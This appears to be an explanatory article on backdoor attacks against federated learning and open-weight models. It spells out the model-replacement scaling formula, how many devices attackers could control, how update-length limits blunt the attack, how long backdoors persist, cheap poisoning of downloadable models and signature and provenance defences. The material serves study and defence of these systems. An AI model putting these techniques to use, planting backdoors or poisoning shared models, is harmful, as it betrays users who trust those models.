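Federated learning lets phones jointly train a next-word prediction model without sending anyone's messages to a server. In each round, the server sends the current shared model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which lists how much every parameter changed. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

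Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that a single device can control this average. Suppose a model has one parameter, now at 2.00, and the server averages ten updates per round. An attacker owns one device and wants the parameter to be 3.00.

| Stage of training | Sum of the nine honest changes | Attacker sends | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly converged | 0 | +1 | 2.10 |
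| Nearly converged | 0 | +10 | 3.00 |
| Early | +4.5 | +10 | 3.45 |

When a server averages changes from ten devices, an attacker's change of +1 to a parameter shrinks to 0.1. Multiplying the change by ten cancels the division, so the parameter lands on the attacker's value. This works best when the model has nearly converged, because the honest devices' changes then differ only in details of their own data and mostly cancel out. Early in training, the honest changes are large and go in the same direction, so the parameter misses the attacker's value and is moved a long way again in the next round.

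A real attacker does this to millions of parameters at once. The server computes the new joint model G′ as

G′ = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ - G)

where G is the current model, Lᵢ is the model that device i sends back, n is the total number of devices and η is a learning rate set on the server. The sum covers the devices in that round. To replace G′ with a backdoored model X, the attacker submits

G + (n/η) · (X - G)

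The factor n/η is 10 in the example and was 100 in both of the paper's main tests. If attackers don't know the factor, they can raise their estimate of it each round and check whether the backdoor works.

One test used a photo classifier with 100 participants, and the backdoor made it label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. The other used a word predictor with about 83,000 participants, and the backdoor made it finish a chosen phrase with the attacker's word. In both, one attacker in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. As with the file-path trigger for command-line agents, innocent users set off these backdoors.

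The success rate then declined as honest training continued. In a word predictor trained for 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Backdoors that used rare phrases also lasted longer than those that used common ones, since few honest users typed the rare phrases and so corrected the model.

An attacker can't choose which training rounds a compromised device joins, because the server picks devices at random. But developers often keep training a model after releasing it, so the device may get many chances to attack after the model has converged.

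### How many devices an attacker could control

Controlling a device's updates is much harder than controlling its data. An attacker can poison a phone keyboard's data by typing the same phrase over and over, and the phone's own software will compute the update. To write the update directly, the attacker has to break into that software. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many devices each kind of attacker could plausibly reach.

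| | Control of data | Control of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the device | Ordinary use | Break-in that lasts |
| Sees the joint model | No | Yes, when the server picks the device |
| Can scale an update | No | Yes |
| Plausible share of devices | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.01% |
| Out of a billion devices | 1 million | 100,000 |

Earlier papers on attacks that lower a model's accuracy assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of devices. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Renting a network of hacked phones might be cheaper, but its owner could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider who could reach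 a tenth of all devices could probably also control the server, so they wouldn't need this attack.

These shares are expert estimates rather than measurements, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. But even if the 0.01% estimate were 100 times too low, the true share would be 1%, still far below the older assumption of 20%.

The researchers then tested attacks that lower accuracy, using simulated devices and plain averaging.

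| Task | Accuracy without attack | Data of 0.1% of devices | Updates of 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(A later section of the paper puts the handwriting losses at about five points for data and two for updates, so those figures are uncertain.)

Random selection explains much of this resistance. The handwriting test had 34,000 devices and used 50 per round. An attacker controlling 0.01% of them would have three or four devices, and at least one would take part in about one round in 200. Real systems can use up to 5,000 devices per round, and an attacker with the same share would appear in about 39% of those rounds. With plain averaging, one huge update is enough to ruin the model however many honest devices take part, so larger rounds help this attacker.

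The researchers also measured damage in a way that favours the defender, by comparing the best accuracy the model reached in any round with and without the attack. If an attacker ruined the model late in training, the model's earlier peak accuracy would still count. An operator could return to that earlier version, but only after noticing the damage.

### What simple defences leave

The defence in the study that needs the fewest resources limits the length of each update. If an update u is longer than a bound B, the server multiplies it by B/‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is its length. With B = 0.05 in the one-parameter example, the attacker's +10 becomes +0.05 and moves the average by 0.005. The attacker would need 200 such rounds to reach 3.00, even if the honest devices' updates never counteracted the attack.

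With this limit, no attack at the plausible shares reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. More elaborate defences did no better. Limiting how many examples each device can contribute also made data poisoning largely ineffective.

However, a server can't easily limit updates it can't see. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that this would hide a scaled update. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed don't use secure aggregation. Most platforms also still rely on simple averaging, so many could add a limit but haven't.

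Backdoors need separate tests because they leave ordinary accuracy intact. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker 10% of the devices, a thousand times the plausible share for an attacker who controls the updates devices send. When those devices sent scaled updates in a single round, the photo backdoor worked 99.4% of the time under plain averaging and never under a limit on update length.

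Attackers did better against the limit when they sent unscaled poisoned updates whenever the server happened to pick them during 300 rounds. A backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern then worked 49% of the time with the limit and 58% without it. IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger against the joint model, worked every time with or without the limit. But its trigger fooled the photo model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so IBA is partly an evasion attack.

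Chen and colleagues also ruled out scaling and had the server pick devices at random. On two tabular datasets, several backdoors that had worked well under easier conditions became weak or erratic, and controlling more devices didn't always help. One reached a high success rate only when the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks on photos and text still worked well. The researchers consider it practical for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of devices. That is 100 to 1,000 times the earlier estimate for controlled updates, so even these results may overstate the attacker's chances.

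An attacker may not need any devices. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that the practical danger may come from honest participants with untrustworthy data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) models an attacker who only supplies poisoned examples for honest participants to collect, much like someone who poisons public web pages. The estimates of how many phones a criminal could hack don't limit this attacker, but the attacker can't scale an update either.

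### How long backdoors last after the attacker leaves

After the patient attack, Dao and colleagues continued honest training for 300 rounds and counted the rounds, up to a maximum of 299, in which the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

| Trigger | Photos, plain averaging | Photos, length limit | Handwriting, plain averaging | Handwriting, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 263 | 127 | 48 | 51 |
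| Unusual natural inputs | 0 | 0 | 198 | 184 |
| Optimised (A3FL) | 299 | 299 | 40 | 78 |
| Optimised (IBA) | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 |

The server's learning rate also matters. A high rate lets the attacker plant a backdoor faster, but lets honest devices erase it faster too.

Newer backdoor attacks are designed to last. *SPA* (2025) reports a backdoor that still worked more than 90% of the time over 900 rounds after a 100-round attack, with no defence in place. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the researchers removed the malicious devices after 400 rounds, and the new backdoor persisted while older types faded. *STAIN-FL* (2026) also found that honest updates alone did not remove its backdoors. All three papers are promoting their own attacks, but Dao and colleagues' independent tests also show that some backdoors outlast hundreds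 of honest rounds.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, try to use honest training as a defence in a related system, where trainers take turns training the model instead of sending updates for averaging. Suppose malicious trainers get a tenth of the turns and a backdoor takes four poisoned steps. If honest steps don't undo partial progress, the attacker needs 40 steps in total on average. If one honest step erases that progress, the four poisoned steps have to come in a row, which takes about 11,000 steps on average.

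The model's owner also checks a random 10% of the steps and gives fewer turns to trainers who cheat. The attacker's chance of success then provably falls towards zero as training continues, provided that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps and leave no time for honest training to erase the backdoor.

### Publishing a tampered model

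Sharing a tampered model avoids all these obstacles. Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it to add a backdoor and upload the result to a site such as Hugging Face. No updates from honest participants dilute the backdoor, and the attacker can test it as often as they like before publishing.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100 (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026). Paxton-Fear needed only ten malicious training examples to make the model execute remote code, according to the news digest *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026). The number of examples matters less here than in web poisoning, because someone who runs the training can easily add more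 examples or repeat the same ones.

In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for even less, under $50. In a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal login details.

In November 2026 researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 plant backdoors in other models by editing their parameters, without any training. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each backdoor cost under $30 and that some changed as little as 0.0003% of the parameters. The targets included models that check images for forbidden content, so an attacker could use this method against the photo filter in the earlier example if the site had downloaded its model from a stranger.

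*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, an older demonstration, describes a similar attack on text filters. It changes a model's first layer so that the model behaves as if its instructions contained an extra line. When used as a phishing detector, the altered model classified every email from the author's domain as safe.

### Why the victim's trust is scarce

Altering a model costs so little that the hard part is getting someone to download it and use it for something valuable. An attacker could offer a useful improvement, imitate a well-known publisher's name or steal the publisher's account. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes ProjectDiscovery as saying that the most popular reason people download altered models without checking them is "abliteration", a cheap edit that removes a model's ability to refuse requests. People who want such a model expect that someone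 has tampered with it.

It isn't clear how many harmful models are in circulation. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most 0.04%. Malicious code in a model's files is a different problem from a backdoor in its parameters, which ordinary code scanners can't read. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes research towards a scanner for backdoored language models. In November, Microsoft researchers were still warning in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and model files could make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

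Signatures solve part of the problem. The publisher hashes the model file and signs the hash with a secret key. A user with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. This protects users from a tampered copy, and from a thief who has the publisher's password but not the key.

But a valid signature doesn't mean the model is safe. If Paxton-Fear had signed her poisoned model, the signature would have been valid. Checking against the original developer's signature doesn't help either, because the check fails for every retrained version, including unpoisoned ones.

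A provenance record goes further by stating which model the publisher started from, which data and code they used, and who ran the training. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to Semgrep's argument that nobody can properly audit a model's parameters, recommends verified provenance records and reproducible training. Someone could repeat a $100 retraining run and compare the results, but repeating the original pretraining would cost far more.

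Even if repeating the training produces the same model, this shows only that the declared data and code produce it. If the declared dataset contains the poisoned examples, the repeat will reproduce the backdoor, so somebody has to inspect the data too. The two runs also have to match exactly, because small differences between honest runs could easily hide a small edit. For example, an edit to 0.0003% of the parameters in a 3-billion-parameter model changes only about 9,000 of them.
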